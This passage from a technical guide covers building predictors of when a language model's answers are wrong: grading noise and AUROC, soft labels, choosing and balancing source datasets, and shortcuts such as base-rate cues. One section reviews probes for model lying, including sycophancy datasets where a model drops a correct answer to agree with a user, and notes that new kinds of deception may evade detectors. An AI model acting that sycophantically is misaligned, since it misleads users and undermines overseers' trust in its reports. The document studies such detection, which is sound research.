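| really correct | really correct | (1 − a)b | 1/2 |
| really wrong | really wrong | a(1 − b) | 1/2 |

Multiplying across and adding up the rows gives (1 − a − b)A + (a + b)/2, which rearranges to

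measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b)(A − 0.5)

With a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and a true AUROC of 0.85, the measured AUROC is 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.745. A perfect predictor would have a measured AUROC of 0.85. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive the special case a = b = p, which results from flipping labels at random with probability p when right and wrong answers are equally common. This kind of noise shrinks all differences in measured AUROC between predictors by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order.

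The same grader can distort measured AUROC much more on one dataset than on another. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini with human labels on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The judge marked 8.5% of the correct answers as wrong and 0.46% of the wrong answers as correct. These rates slightly understate its errors, because the comparison left out answers on which the judge had changed its verdict from wrong to right. If half of a target model's answers are right, that judge would turn a true AUROC of 0.85 into about 0.82. If 90% are right, about 43% of the answers labelled wrong are really correct, and the measured AUROC drops to about 0.70. A builder could easily mistake this drop for a failure to transfer.

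Grading errors that depend on the predictor's score are worse than those that don't, because they can change how methods rank. Santilli and colleagues show this for answer length. If the grader tends to mark long answers wrong and the predictor tends to give them low scores, the shared bias makes the predictor look better than it is.

Noisy training labels cause a different problem. Let p be the true probability that an answer is right, e the share of right answers that the grader fails, and f the share of wrong answers that it passes. The predictor then learns to output

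(1 − e)p + f(1 − p)

Grading errors are fairly harmless within one dataset. If the grader rejects a fraction e of right answers and accepts a fraction f of wrong ones, the predictor's output still rises with the true probability p that an answer is right, as long as e + f is below 1. So with enough data, the ranking is preserved and recalibration can correct the probabilities. This no longer holds when pooled datasets have different graders. Suppose f is zero everywhere, but exact match rejects 40% of right answers in a trivia set while a judge rejects 5% in a reading set. An answer with a 0.8 probability of being right should then get 0.48 in the trivia set and 0.76 in the reading set. A predictor can therefore lower its training loss by recognizing which dataset a question comes from and applying that grader's strictness. That knowledge is useless on a held-out domain, and it will lower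 the scores for no reason if the new questions look like trivia.

The gap between graders can be wider in real data than in this example. ROUGE marked 7.8% of Mistral's answers to the open Natural Questions as correct, while the judge marked 39.0% as correct. Putting five short sample answers in the prompt brought these rates closer together, to 20.9% and 35.8%, because the model's answers came closer to the format of the references.

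No published study appears to have regraded a whole pooled training set by one rule and measured whether transfer improved. The closest is *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which added 15% noise to the training labels for detectors of bad answers and tested them on clean labels. The noise made a fine-tuned detector perform worse. This supports using clean labels in general, but the case for grading consistently across datasets still rests mostly on the argument above.

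### Soft labels and cut-offs

A predictor that sees only the question can train on a soft label, the share of K sampled answers that are correct. Kadavath and colleagues used 30 samples. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used 50 for small models and 5 for a larger one that took a lot of compute to run. If the true success rate is 0.5, the label's standard error is 0.07 with 50 samples and 0.22 with 5.

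With the usual cross-entropy loss, training on a soft label s is the same as training on all K answers separately, since their average loss is

−[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

Turning s into a yes or no therefore loses information. Some methods still need a yes or no, and there are several ways to get one. Suppose a model is right on 3 of 10 samples, and the other seven agree on one wrong answer. A majority vote gives "no", while the rule "at least one sample is right" gives "yes". The label from a single answer, generated by always choosing the most likely token, could be either. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that none of these targets was consistently best. Their probe for a small maths model had an AUROC of 0.84 for single answers and 0.76 for majority votes, but for a general model of the same size the scores were 0.68 and 0.85.

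A cut-off of 0.5 on the model's success rate is the natural default, but on a hard task it may leave almost no positive examples. A builder could lower it to 0.25 for that task, but a positive label would then mean "solves this at least a quarter of the time", and a predictor trained on data with both cut-offs would no longer estimate one probability. Keeping the soft labels, which record the success rate itself, avoids this problem.

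Cut-offs also make labels unstable. A question with a true success rate of 0.4 will get at least 5 out of 10 correct, and so be labelled "yes", 37% of the time. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 1,023 maths problems, using a cut-off of 0.1 to define the hard ones. They sampled the problems twice and divided the number labelled hard both times by the number labelled hard at least once. With 8 to 16 samples per problem, the result was 0.63 to 0.73, and they project that reaching 0.90 would take 242 samples per problem. Most of the disagreement was about problems near the cut-off, so the figures would differ for another cut-off or dataset.

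*Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) drops the doubtful cases. It counts a question as known if at least seven sampled answers are right and as unknown if at least seven are wrong. This gives cleaner training labels, but a test set built the same way would be too easy because it would leave out the questions where a good probability is most useful.

A less accurate label can be better to train on. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), models learned to state their confidence better from a probe's scores than from sampling estimates, even though sampling estimated a question's success rate more accurately.

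### Wrong answers written by another model

When the target model makes few mistakes, another model can write wrong answers. These are easy to produce and come already labelled, but the labels may be false. *Delulu* (2026) started from about 40,000 pairs of code completions in which a language model had written the faulty version. Some of the supposedly faulty code was valid, so *Delulu* ran the code and had experts review it.

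Even when the labels are correct, a probe can learn something other than correctness. *Inside-Out* (2025) warns that if the right answers come from the dataset and the wrong ones are made up, a probe can learn which answers the target model finds likely rather than which are true. It could also learn to tell two writing styles apart. Using the target model's own mistakes as the wrong answers avoids this, but the probe can then succeed just by recognizing hard questions. *Inside-Out* therefore trains only on questions the model gets right by default, and uses plausible wrong answers that the model generated as the negative examples.

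That design suits a predictor that chooses between answers to the same question. For triage, where recognizing hard questions helps, the model's ordinary mistakes are better training data. In either case, the test set should contain only the target model's own answers.

### A grading procedure

For the six datasets in the test plan, the builder could proceed as follows.

1. Write down one meaning for the label. Here it is "the target model's answer agrees with the reference answer". On HotpotQA and on Natural Questions with passages, support from the passage is then a separate matter.
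2. Ask for short answers in a fixed format, with a few examples in the prompt.
3. Use exact rules where they exist. GSM8K and MATH need a program that extracts the final answer and treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal.
4. Grade the other four datasets with one judge and one prompt, and don't let the target model grade itself. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) marks such cases and doesn't rely on them for its main conclusions.
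5. Store refusals and answers that the software couldn't parse as categories of their own, and apply the same policy to them everywhere.
6. Save the raw answers, so that regrading doesn't require running the model again.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) used a single Llama model with 70 billion parameters to judge question answering, maths, translation and summaries. But correctness means something different for a summary than for a maths answer, and Santilli and colleagues advise checking a judge against people before using it on a new task. A small sample can be enough for this check. For *HalluCounter* (2025), three experts labelled 500 answers before the team chose a grader. The language-model graders they tried did about equally well, so the team chose an open model that was cheaper to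 run.

### Auditing the labels by hand

After grading, someone should read a sample from every dataset, say 100 answers labelled correct and 100 labelled wrong, without seeing the label or the predictor's score. The share of mislabelled answers in each group estimates a and b. If the estimates are 0.1 and 0.2, their standard errors are 0.03 and 0.04, and 1 − a − b is 0.70 ± 0.05. A measured AUROC of 0.745 then corresponds to a true value between about 0.83 and 0.88.

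Reading a sample of graded answers also reveals mistakes that a program can fix. The stored labels behind *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) marked "true" as wrong when the reference answer was "yes", and marked correct answers to true-or-false questions as wrong because the reference was a letter. Such errors recur across questions of the same type, so a few in a sample of 200 can mean hundreds in the dataset. The builder should correct the grading rule, regrade everything and draw a fresh sample.

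The last check compares the mislabelled answers with the rest. If they are unusually long, or if the predictor gave them unusually low scores, the grading errors are not independent of the predictor's scores, so the correction formula doesn't apply and the builder has to change the grader.

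## Choosing how many source datasets to use, and which

Each source dataset needs its own grading rule and audit. If someone checks 200 answers by hand per dataset, forty datasets require checking 8,000 answers, so a builder needs some idea of how much each additional dataset will help. Most of the evidence on this comes from probes on frozen activations, which train quickly enough for researchers to try many combinations of datasets.

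### The 49-dataset study

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, ran the main experiment on the number of sources. They collected 49 datasets and grouped similar ones into 17 tasks, such as sentiment analysis, reading comprehension and paraphrase detection. They used 14 tasks, containing 41 datasets, for training, though the count of 41 appears to treat six topics from one true-or-false collection as separate datasets. They used the other three tasks, containing eight datasets, only for testing: short factual questions, news summaries, and choosing how a sentence or story continues.

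The main target model was Llama 2 7B Chat, but it did not write the answers. The researchers gave it texts that already contained a right or wrong answer and recorded its activations h at the last token. They then trained two kinds of probe, with y = 1 for a right answer and y = 0 for a wrong one. Logistic regression looks for the weights θ that minimize

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log σ(θ·hᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(θ·hᵢ))]

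The mean-difference probe, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues later used on questions alone, needs no such search:

θ = (average h over right answers) − (average h over wrong answers)

Both probes call an answer right if θ·h is at least zero.

The activations came from attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers, and each outputs 128 numbers. Liu and colleagues trained a preliminary probe on every head, using the pooled training data, and measured its accuracy on 100 validation examples from each training dataset. They kept the best heads for each dataset, removed duplicates, and joined the remaining outputs into one long input for the final probe. Keeping one or two heads per dataset usually worked best. Probes on heads were at least three points more accurate than probes on whole-layer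 activations. Liu and colleagues chose all these settings using only the training tasks.

For comparison, a logistic-regression probe trained on TruthfulQA alone was right 82.3% of the time on new TruthfulQA questions but only 54.4% on the eight test datasets, where guessing gives 50%. The next table shows average accuracy on the same eight datasets after pooling. Its three columns show results when a family, a dataset, or only the test examples were withheld from training. Self-evaluation is a form of P(True) in which the model chooses between "correct" and "wrong".

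| Method | Test task absent from training | Other datasets of that task added | Test dataset added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 69.2% | 71.4% | 79.1% |
| Mean difference | 70.5% | 69.5% | 71.6% |
| Self-evaluation | 64.8% | 66.1% | 68.7% |

Pooling datasets raised logistic regression's accuracy on unseen tasks by about 15 points. Some of that gain probably comes from using TruthfulQA as the single-source baseline, because its questions about misconceptions are unlike those in most other datasets. A more typical dataset might have been a stronger baseline.

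The lead over self-evaluation is smaller, at four to six points, and it varies with the target model. On Mistral 7B, the mean-difference probe reached 77.1%, compared with 64.3% for the best baseline, which used answer probabilities. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the probe reached 73.9% and self-evaluation 72.7%. If the target model is already good at judging answers, training on 41 datasets of this kind may add little.

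Two of the eight test datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, were also not entirely new, because the training tasks included versions of them in which GPT-4 had expanded the short answers into full sentences. Leaving both out doesn't change the conclusion. On the other six, the mean-difference probe averages 72.2% and self-evaluation averages 65.2%.

### More datasets or more examples

Liu and colleagues varied the number of tasks and the number of examples separately, which Kadavath and colleagues did not do in 2022. As they raised the number of training tasks from one to 14, accuracy on the unseen tasks generally rose. When they kept all the datasets but cut the training examples from 800 per dataset to 10, or from up to 32,800 in total to roughly 410, accuracy stayed about the same.

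The smaller number doesn't include the labelled data used to choose the heads, which was 100 validation examples per dataset, or the additional data used to choose the other settings. A builder with only 10 graded answers from each source would have to choose the layer or heads in advance.

A simple calculation shows why more datasets could help when more examples don't. Suppose a mean-difference probe trained on dataset d finds the direction g + s_d, where g separates right from wrong answers in every dataset and s_d does so only in that one. Averaging over n datasets gives g + (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n. If the specific parts are perpendicular to g and to one another, and all have length s, the cosine of the angle between this average and g is

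|g| / √(|g|² + s²/n)

If s is three times as long as g, the cosine is 0.32 for one dataset, 0.55 for four, 0.80 for 16 and 0.94 for 64. Adding examples from one dataset only makes the estimate of g + s_d more precise. Real activations are messier, but the calculation also suggests that variety will fail when many datasets share the same quirk, because averaging doesn't remove it.

### Artefacts of synthetic wrong answers

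The multiple-choice datasets among the 49 come with wrong options, but many of the others list only right answers, so Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write convincing false ones. A probe may therefore have learned to recognize GPT-4's style instead of correctness. Logistic regression's accuracy on each test dataset helps show how much this matters.

| Test dataset | Origin of wrong answers | Test task absent | Other datasets of that task added | Test dataset added too |
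|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | GPT-4 | 63.9% | 64.7% | 67.3% |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4 | 71.4% | 71.5% | 74.5% |
| XSum summaries | GPT-4 | 64.0% | 65.6% | 90.2% |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | GPT-4 | 80.7% | 85.3% | 95.9% |
| SciQ | the dataset | 76.9% | 79.5% | 82.8% |
| Story Cloze | the dataset | 70.7% | 68.8% | 73.0% |
| HellaSwag | the dataset | 64.4% | 67.1% | 73.8% |
| CoPA | the dataset | 62.0% | 68.5% | 75.0% |

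On average, other datasets of the same task added 2.1 points, and the test dataset itself added another 7.7. More than half of the 7.7-point gain came from the two summary datasets, and the other six gained 4.4 points on average.

Artefacts are also most likely in the summaries, because people wrote the right ones and GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones, and a summary leaves more room for differences in style than a short answer such as a name. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the whole target model on the same data, and the results again suggest artefacts. With CNN/Daily Mail examples in its training data, the model recognized wrong summaries from that dataset with 99.4% accuracy, which is suspiciously high for finding factual errors in summaries of long articles. Adding the CNN/Daily Mail examples also lowered its accuracy on XSum from 78.7% to 58.2%, whereas learning to check summaries against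 articles should have raised it.

However, GPT-4's writing style can't easily explain the result on unseen tasks. The mean-difference probe averaged 71.5% on the four datasets that supply their own wrong options, where recognizing GPT-4's style would not help, and 69.4% on the four whose wrong options GPT-4 wrote.

It is harder to rule out a shortcut that *Inside-Out* warns about, which is judging answers by how probable they are under the target model. Answer probabilities alone reached 60.9% on the unseen tasks, so they explain some of the probes' success but probably not all of it. A target model's own mistakes may be harder to detect, because the model gave them enough probability to generate them. The 41-dataset result is therefore good evidence that variety helps, but accuracy will probably differ on real model answers.

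### Domains that fail in pairs and succeed together

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at which domains share a signal. They wrote or adapted true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. They also used three existing honesty tests, including one about insider trading, and built two new datasets of lies.

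In the sycophancy dataset, the model first answers a science or maths question by itself. It then gets the same question from a user who claims expertise and suggests an answer. The example counts as a lie if the model drops its original answer to agree with the user. In the expectation-inverted dataset, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement counts as the lie.

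Probes on Llama 3.3 70B had AUROCs above 0.95 within each domain. They also transferred well among the five types of statement. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on facts about the world. On the two new lying datasets, the same probes had AUROCs of only about 0.55. In the other direction, a probe trained on expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements.

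The 0.28 is partly due to the labels in the inverted dataset, which mark true statements as lies. A probe trained on them learns to give some true statements low scores. Anyone training a correctness predictor should relabel such data or leave it out. The sycophancy result is more relevant here. The researchers repeated that experiment using only questions the model had originally answered correctly, so that giving in to the user meant giving a wrong answer, and the results were much the same. A predictor trained on plain questions may therefore miss mistakes caused by a user's suggestion.

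A linear probe trained on all ten domains did well on each of them, about as well as the best single-domain probe for that domain. Ying and colleagues conclude that some directions are common to all the domains, even though probes trained on one domain often fail to find them. They also found directions that work in only one domain, which fits the sum g + s_d in the calculation above.

But the joint probe had trained on every domain it was tested on, with only the test examples held back, so it could succeed without any signal common to all the domains. Suppose right and wrong answers differ along direction u in one domain and along a perpendicular direction v in another. A probe with weights u + v can rank answers well in both, but it will be at chance in a third domain where they differ along a direction perpendicular to both. The joint result is therefore useful to a builder who can collect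 examples of every kind of question the predictor will face. It is little evidence that the probe would work in an eleventh domain, and Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

### Using probe similarity to choose sources

Ying and colleagues could predict almost exactly which pairs of domains would transfer. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, they computed

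similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test domain. This similarity explained 98% of the variance in AUROC between pairs of domains (R² = 0.98). The ordinary cosine between the weights, which ignores Σ, explained 56%.

The similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, because the numerator is the covariance of the scores and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. For example, suppose the activations have two independent components, with variances 100 and 1, and the probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, which suggests that the probes disagree. But the similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, because nearly all the variation is in the component on which they agree. Weight vectors that point in different directions, as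 in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, are therefore weak evidence that two tasks share no signal.

Forecasting transfer to a new domain with this method requires labels from that domain, because one of the two probes must be trained there. With those labels, it is easier to test the source probe directly and measure its AUROC.

The similarity is more useful for comparing sources that already have labels. A builder could train a small probe on each candidate dataset and correlate the probes' scores. If the scores for two trivia datasets correlate at 0.95, the second dataset probably adds little, and the money would be better spent on a source with a lower correlation. A strongly negative correlation is a reason to check whether the labels mean the same thing in both datasets.

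Unlabelled questions from the new domain can also help in choosing sources. If the scores from probes trained on two sources barely correlate on the model's activations for these questions, the probes can't both be ranking its answers well. Agreement is less informative, since both probes may rely on the same shortcut.

These correlations are specific to one target model, so a builder who changes the model should compute them again. Probes trained on four types of statement had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of Llama 70B, but 0.62 in the chat version, which was further trained to act as an assistant.

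### Two neuron studies with different results

Two studies from 2026 tested transfer with much sparser probes and reached different conclusions. Both start from a claim that a model's hallucinations can be predicted from a tiny fraction of its neurons (the individual units in its feed-forward layers). They measure how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output, then fit a logistic regression to these measurements with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. The neurons with nonzero weights are called "hallucination neurons".

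Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, used five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of six domains. Average AUROC was 0.783 when the training and test domains were the same and 0.563 when they differed, with a large gap for every model. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, trained probes for Gemma 3 4B on three question-answering datasets. All six transfers from one dataset to another were better than chance, with AUROC from 0.626 to 0.868.

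The choice of domains explains much of the difference. Cavus and colleagues used general trivia, biomedical questions and web searches, all with short factual answers. Vaddi and Vaddi used trivia, legal rulings, financial news sentiment, school science, moral judgements and finding security flaws in code. Their best transfers were between law and science, at 0.70 and 0.72. They suggest that the two share a kind of reasoning, but both datasets are multiple choice, so the shared format could also be responsible. Orgad and colleagues had also found transfer mainly between datasets that need similar skills.

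Cavus and colleagues also had easier test questions. They sampled ten answers per question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. This removes the doubtful cases and probably raises AUROC. Their results also vary between runs. The probe for web questions had an AUROC of 0.628 on its own domain in one run and 0.702 in another, so small differences between their transfer scores mean little.

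Some of Vaddi and Vaddi's probes scored well below chance on new domains. For one model, a probe trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral judgements. They interpret such cases as a sign that some neurons play opposite roles in different domains. A simpler possible explanation is that the probe learned to recognize which answer the model gave. This can predict mistakes when a task has two answers and the model overuses one of them, but the pattern may reverse on the next task. The test sets were also small, some with as few as 26 examples.

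Two domains may share a signal even when the neurons selected for them differ. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected across their three datasets, 19 were strongly correlated with at least one neuron they left out. The penalty makes the choice among such near-duplicates more or less arbitrary. The biomedical and web-question probes had no neurons in common, yet each ranked answers from the other's dataset better than chance.

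The same study shows why accuracy can be a misleading measure of transfer. The web-question probe had an AUROC of 0.809 on biomedical questions, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, was only 0.540. It ranked the answers fairly well but put most of them on the same side of its threshold, a problem that recalibration could fix. Two other transfers had balanced accuracies of 0.500 and 0.502.

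This effect may explain part of the 41-dataset result. Liu and colleagues report accuracy, and their mean-difference probe trained on TruthfulQA scored between 49.6% and 53.1% on every test dataset. Either the probe could not rank the answers at all, or it gave nearly all of them scores on the same side of zero. Pooling datasets may have improved the threshold as well as the direction.

Both neuron studies trained each probe on a single domain, so their results don't contradict the case for pooling datasets. They show how risky it is to rely on one source.

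### Which single sources transfer best

The neuron studies also allow a comparison of sources. The last column averages each source's AUROC over the other domains in the same study.

| Study | Source | AUROC on its own domain | Average AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Trivia | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | School science | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Moral judgements | 0.85 | 0.57 |
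| Vaddi and Vaddi | Legal rulings | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Financial sentiment | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Security flaws in code | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Cavus and colleagues | Trivia | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Cavus and colleagues | Web questions | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Cavus and colleagues | Biomedical questions | 0.97 | 0.64 |

TriviaQA ranks first as a source in both studies, though in the first its lead over most of the others is tiny. A high AUROC on the source's own domain is a poor predictor of transfer. The biomedical probe was almost perfect on its own domain but the worst of the three probes on other domains. When the domains differ as much as those in Vaddi and Vaddi, no single source does well, and adding a source that resembles the intended use is more useful than searching for the best single one.

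Simple true and false statements can be surprisingly good training data. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on short statements about topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements, then tested them on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for MMLU exam questions. These probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself.

Clean, unambiguous labels may be the reason, but the MMLU probes also had only about 4,000 question-and-answer pairs to train on. The model has 4,096 activations per layer, so a probe could easily fit chance patterns in a training set that small. The experiment supports including simple statements in the mix, but it isn't strong enough to show that they can replace data from the target domain.

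Bao and colleagues also tested the statement-trained probe on answers written by the target model. On TriviaQA, 55.3% of the model's sampled answers were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of the sampled answers, and 64.1% of the accepted answers were right. By these figures, it kept about 93% of the right answers but rejected only about 35% of the wrong ones. A triage system would need a stricter threshold or a better predictor.

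Source datasets could also include questions the model cannot possibly answer. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) built datasets on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. The datasets contained true statements, false statements and statements about invented things, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate. Across 16 models, probes trained only on the true and false statements often confidently classified the statements about invented things as true or false.

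Their own method learned a third class, "neither", and transferred better to datasets it wasn't trained on. It also used every token in the statement and a different training procedure, so the gain doesn't come from the extra data alone. A similar step for a correctness predictor would be to include questions too obscure for the target model and grade its actual answers as usual.

### Unfamiliar phrasing

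Some losses on new data are unrelated to the choice of sources. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, changing the word order, or translating them into French and Spanish. They trained a new probe on each altered version, so a lower AUROC means that the model's activations separate true from false statements less clearly, even for a probe trained on the new phrasing.

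On simple statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96 before the text was changed. AUROC fell as the changes made the text less predictable to the model, and translation lowered it more than its effect on predictability would suggest. The decline was steepest on MMLU and appeared in all four model families tested.

Negation was different, because putting "not" into a statement and reversing its label did not lower the AUROC of a probe trained on negated statements. But when Bao and colleagues trained probes on positive statements and tested them on negated ones, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B beat chance on only four of six topics. The information was probably in the model's activations, but the probes did not learn to use it from positive statements alone. Adding negated statements to the training data should help in such a case.

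The two cases suggest a quick check before collecting more data. If a predictor does badly on a new kind of text, the builder can train a small probe on that text alone. A high AUROC means that the activations contain a usable signal and that better sources could help the predictor use it. If the AUROC stays low with enough examples, more sources are unlikely to help this kind of probe, and it may be better to correct typos in the questions or translate them before giving them to the target model.

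### When to stop adding datasets

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that grading a few answers from many datasets works better than grading many answers from a few. But each dataset needs its own grading rule and audit, however few of its answers are graded, which is a reason to use fewer datasets. A builder can find a reasonable balance by measuring how quickly transfer improves as more of the datasets they already have are added to training.

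Suppose the builder has nine task families for training and has set the final test families aside.

1. Decide what gain would justify the next round of collecting and auditing, for example 0.02 in average AUROC.
2. Draw several random sets of one, two and four families, and use all nine possible sets of eight.
3. Train a probe on each set with the same total number of examples, say 800. One family then supplies all 800, while eight families supply 100 each.
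4. Test each probe on the training families outside its set, and average the results for each set size.
5. Stop collecting when doubling the number of families adds less than the gain chosen in step 1.

The results could look like this, with invented numbers.

| Families in training | Average AUROC on families left out | Gain from doubling | AUROC on the worst family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | | 0.50 |
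| 2 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.52 |

The builder should stop here, because another doubling would take about eight new families. At two datasets each, that means reading 3,200 more answers in the audits for a gain that is likely to be 0.01 or less. The builder should base this decision on an interval computed over families. If the gain from four to eight could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.02 and 0.04, the curve hasn't clearly levelled off, and a few easy additions are still worth trying.

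The builder needs to decide separately how to handle the family of questions on which the predictor does worst, because average performance can level off while performance on one family stays at chance, as it did on sycophantic lies for probes trained on plain statements. More sources of the usual kind won't fix that. The builder can look for a dataset that resembles the weak family or send all such questions to a person.

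Adding a new dataset can also lower AUROC on most of the other families. Before dropping it, the builder should check its labels and where its wrong answers came from, since regrading may fix the problem. The builder should use only the training families to decide whether to drop it.

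## Balancing domains and correct-answer rates

After choosing source datasets, a builder has to decide how much each one should count in training. Datasets differ in size, so a large one can dominate the pool. They also differ in base rate, the share of questions the target model gets right. As with inconsistent grading, this lets a predictor lower its training loss by recognizing the dataset, even if it can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

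### The base-rate shortcut

Suppose the pool contains 100 of the target model's answers from each of two domains, with 80 correct in domain A and 30 correct in domain B. A predictor that uses only the domain scores every answer in A 0.8 and every answer in B 0.3. Its pooled AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each matching one of the 110 correct answers with one of the 90 wrong ones, in which the correct answer scores higher, with ties counted as half.

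| Right answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Credit per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 80 × 70 = 5,600 | 1 |
| B | A | 30 × 20 = 600 | 0 |
| A | A | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | 1/2 |
| B | B | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | 1/2 |

The credits add up to 7,450 out of 9,900, an AUROC of about 0.75. Inside either domain every pair is a tie, so the AUROC there is exactly 0.5. For any two domains of equal size with base rates p and q, where p is the higher, the shortcut gives

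pooled AUROC = 0.5 + (p − q) / [2(p + q)(2 − p − q)]

The ordinary loss rewards this shortcut. Always predicting 0.55, the overall share of right answers, gives an average cross-entropy of 0.688, while predicting each domain's own share lowers it to 0.556. The shortcut also helps on new answers from A and B, since answers from A are more likely to be right, but it does harm on a held-out domain. If a set of hard questions there happens to look like A, the predictor will score all the answers near 0.8.

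It is easy to identify which dataset a prompt came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a linear classifier did this with 89% accuracy across 17 datasets, using a Llama model's last-layer activations.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well such cues predict correctness. They trained a classifier on the output of a small text encoder (22.7 million parameters) that sees only the question, to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions where Llama does very well in some domains and very badly in others, the classifier's AUROC was 0.83. It fell to 0.58 when the training and test domains didn't overlap. The AUROC of a probe on Llama's activations also fell, from 0.89 to 0.70, but its lead over the question-only classifier doubled from 0.06 to 0.12.

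A question's format can act as a shortcut in the same way. A model can answer a two-way question correctly half the time by guessing. When Seo and colleagues removed such questions from HotpotQA, the probe's AUROC dropped from 0.81 to 0.73. Developers should therefore treat two-way questions as a separate domain, even when they come from the same dataset as open questions.

### Pooled and within-domain AUROC

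Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits pooled AUROC into two parts:

pooled = λ × within + (1 − λ) × between

Bulut applies it to repeated attempts at the same problem, but it works equally well for domains. λ is then the share of right-wrong pairs that come from the same domain. In the example, that is 3,700/9,900, or 0.37. With k domains of equal size and similar base rates, λ is about 1/k. A pool of 40 such datasets has a λ of about 0.025, so its pooled AUROC depends almost entirely on comparisons between datasets. Adding datasets may improve the predictor, but it makes pooled AUROC a worse measure of whether the predictor can find errors within a dataset.

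The effect is strongest when each question counts as its own group. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give the example of an AI agent that attempts two programming tasks ten times each and solves one nine times and the other once. A score that depends only on the task has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts and 0.50 within each task. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a confidence measure was higher for the right answer than for the wrong one in 80.1% of pairs from different questions but only 58.3% of pairs from the same question. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the first figure, because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions.

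Bulut also rebuilt a published probe that seemed to predict, from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning, whether the final answer would be correct. The rebuilt probe's AUROC was 0.849 when all problems were pooled, but 0.496, about chance, among answers to the same problem.

The within-question test is unfair to a predictor that sees only the question, because it gives all answers to a question the same score and so gets exactly 0.5. P(IK) should instead be compared within a dataset, as in the earlier test plan. A predictor that passes only the pooled test may still be useful. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that knowing which tasks are hard helped them divide a fixed computing budget among tasks, and helped more than stopping unpromising attempts early.

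### Balancing the size of domains

One flexible way to balance datasets is to sample each in proportion to nᵅ, where n is its size. Suppose three datasets have 90,000, 9,000 and 1,000 graded examples, and the builder trains on 9,000 draws from them. Setting α to 1 keeps the natural proportions, so the datasets contribute about 8,100, 810 and 90 draws. Setting α to 0 gives about 3,000 draws from each. A simpler method is to cap the number of examples any dataset can contribute.

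| Scheme | Large | Medium | Small | Average uses of each small-dataset example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions (α = 1) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.09 |
| Square root (α = 0.5) | 70% | 22% | 7% | 0.67 |
| Cap of 5,000 per dataset | 45% | 45% | 9% | 0.82 |
| Equal (α = 0) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3 |

Equal sampling uses each example in the small dataset three times, which also repeats any grading mistakes, and it leaves out nearly 97% of the large dataset. The cap and the power are compromises, but each adds a setting to choose. Weighting each example by nᵅ⁻¹ in the loss gives the same proportions while using every example.

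Probes seem to perform almost as well when some examples are left out, as in the 49-dataset study. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used at most 1,000 problems from each dataset after a pilot experiment showed that the limit did not reduce performance.

None of these schemes removes the base-rate shortcut. Domains A and B were already the same size, and the shortcut still gave an AUROC of 0.75.

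### Balancing right and wrong answers

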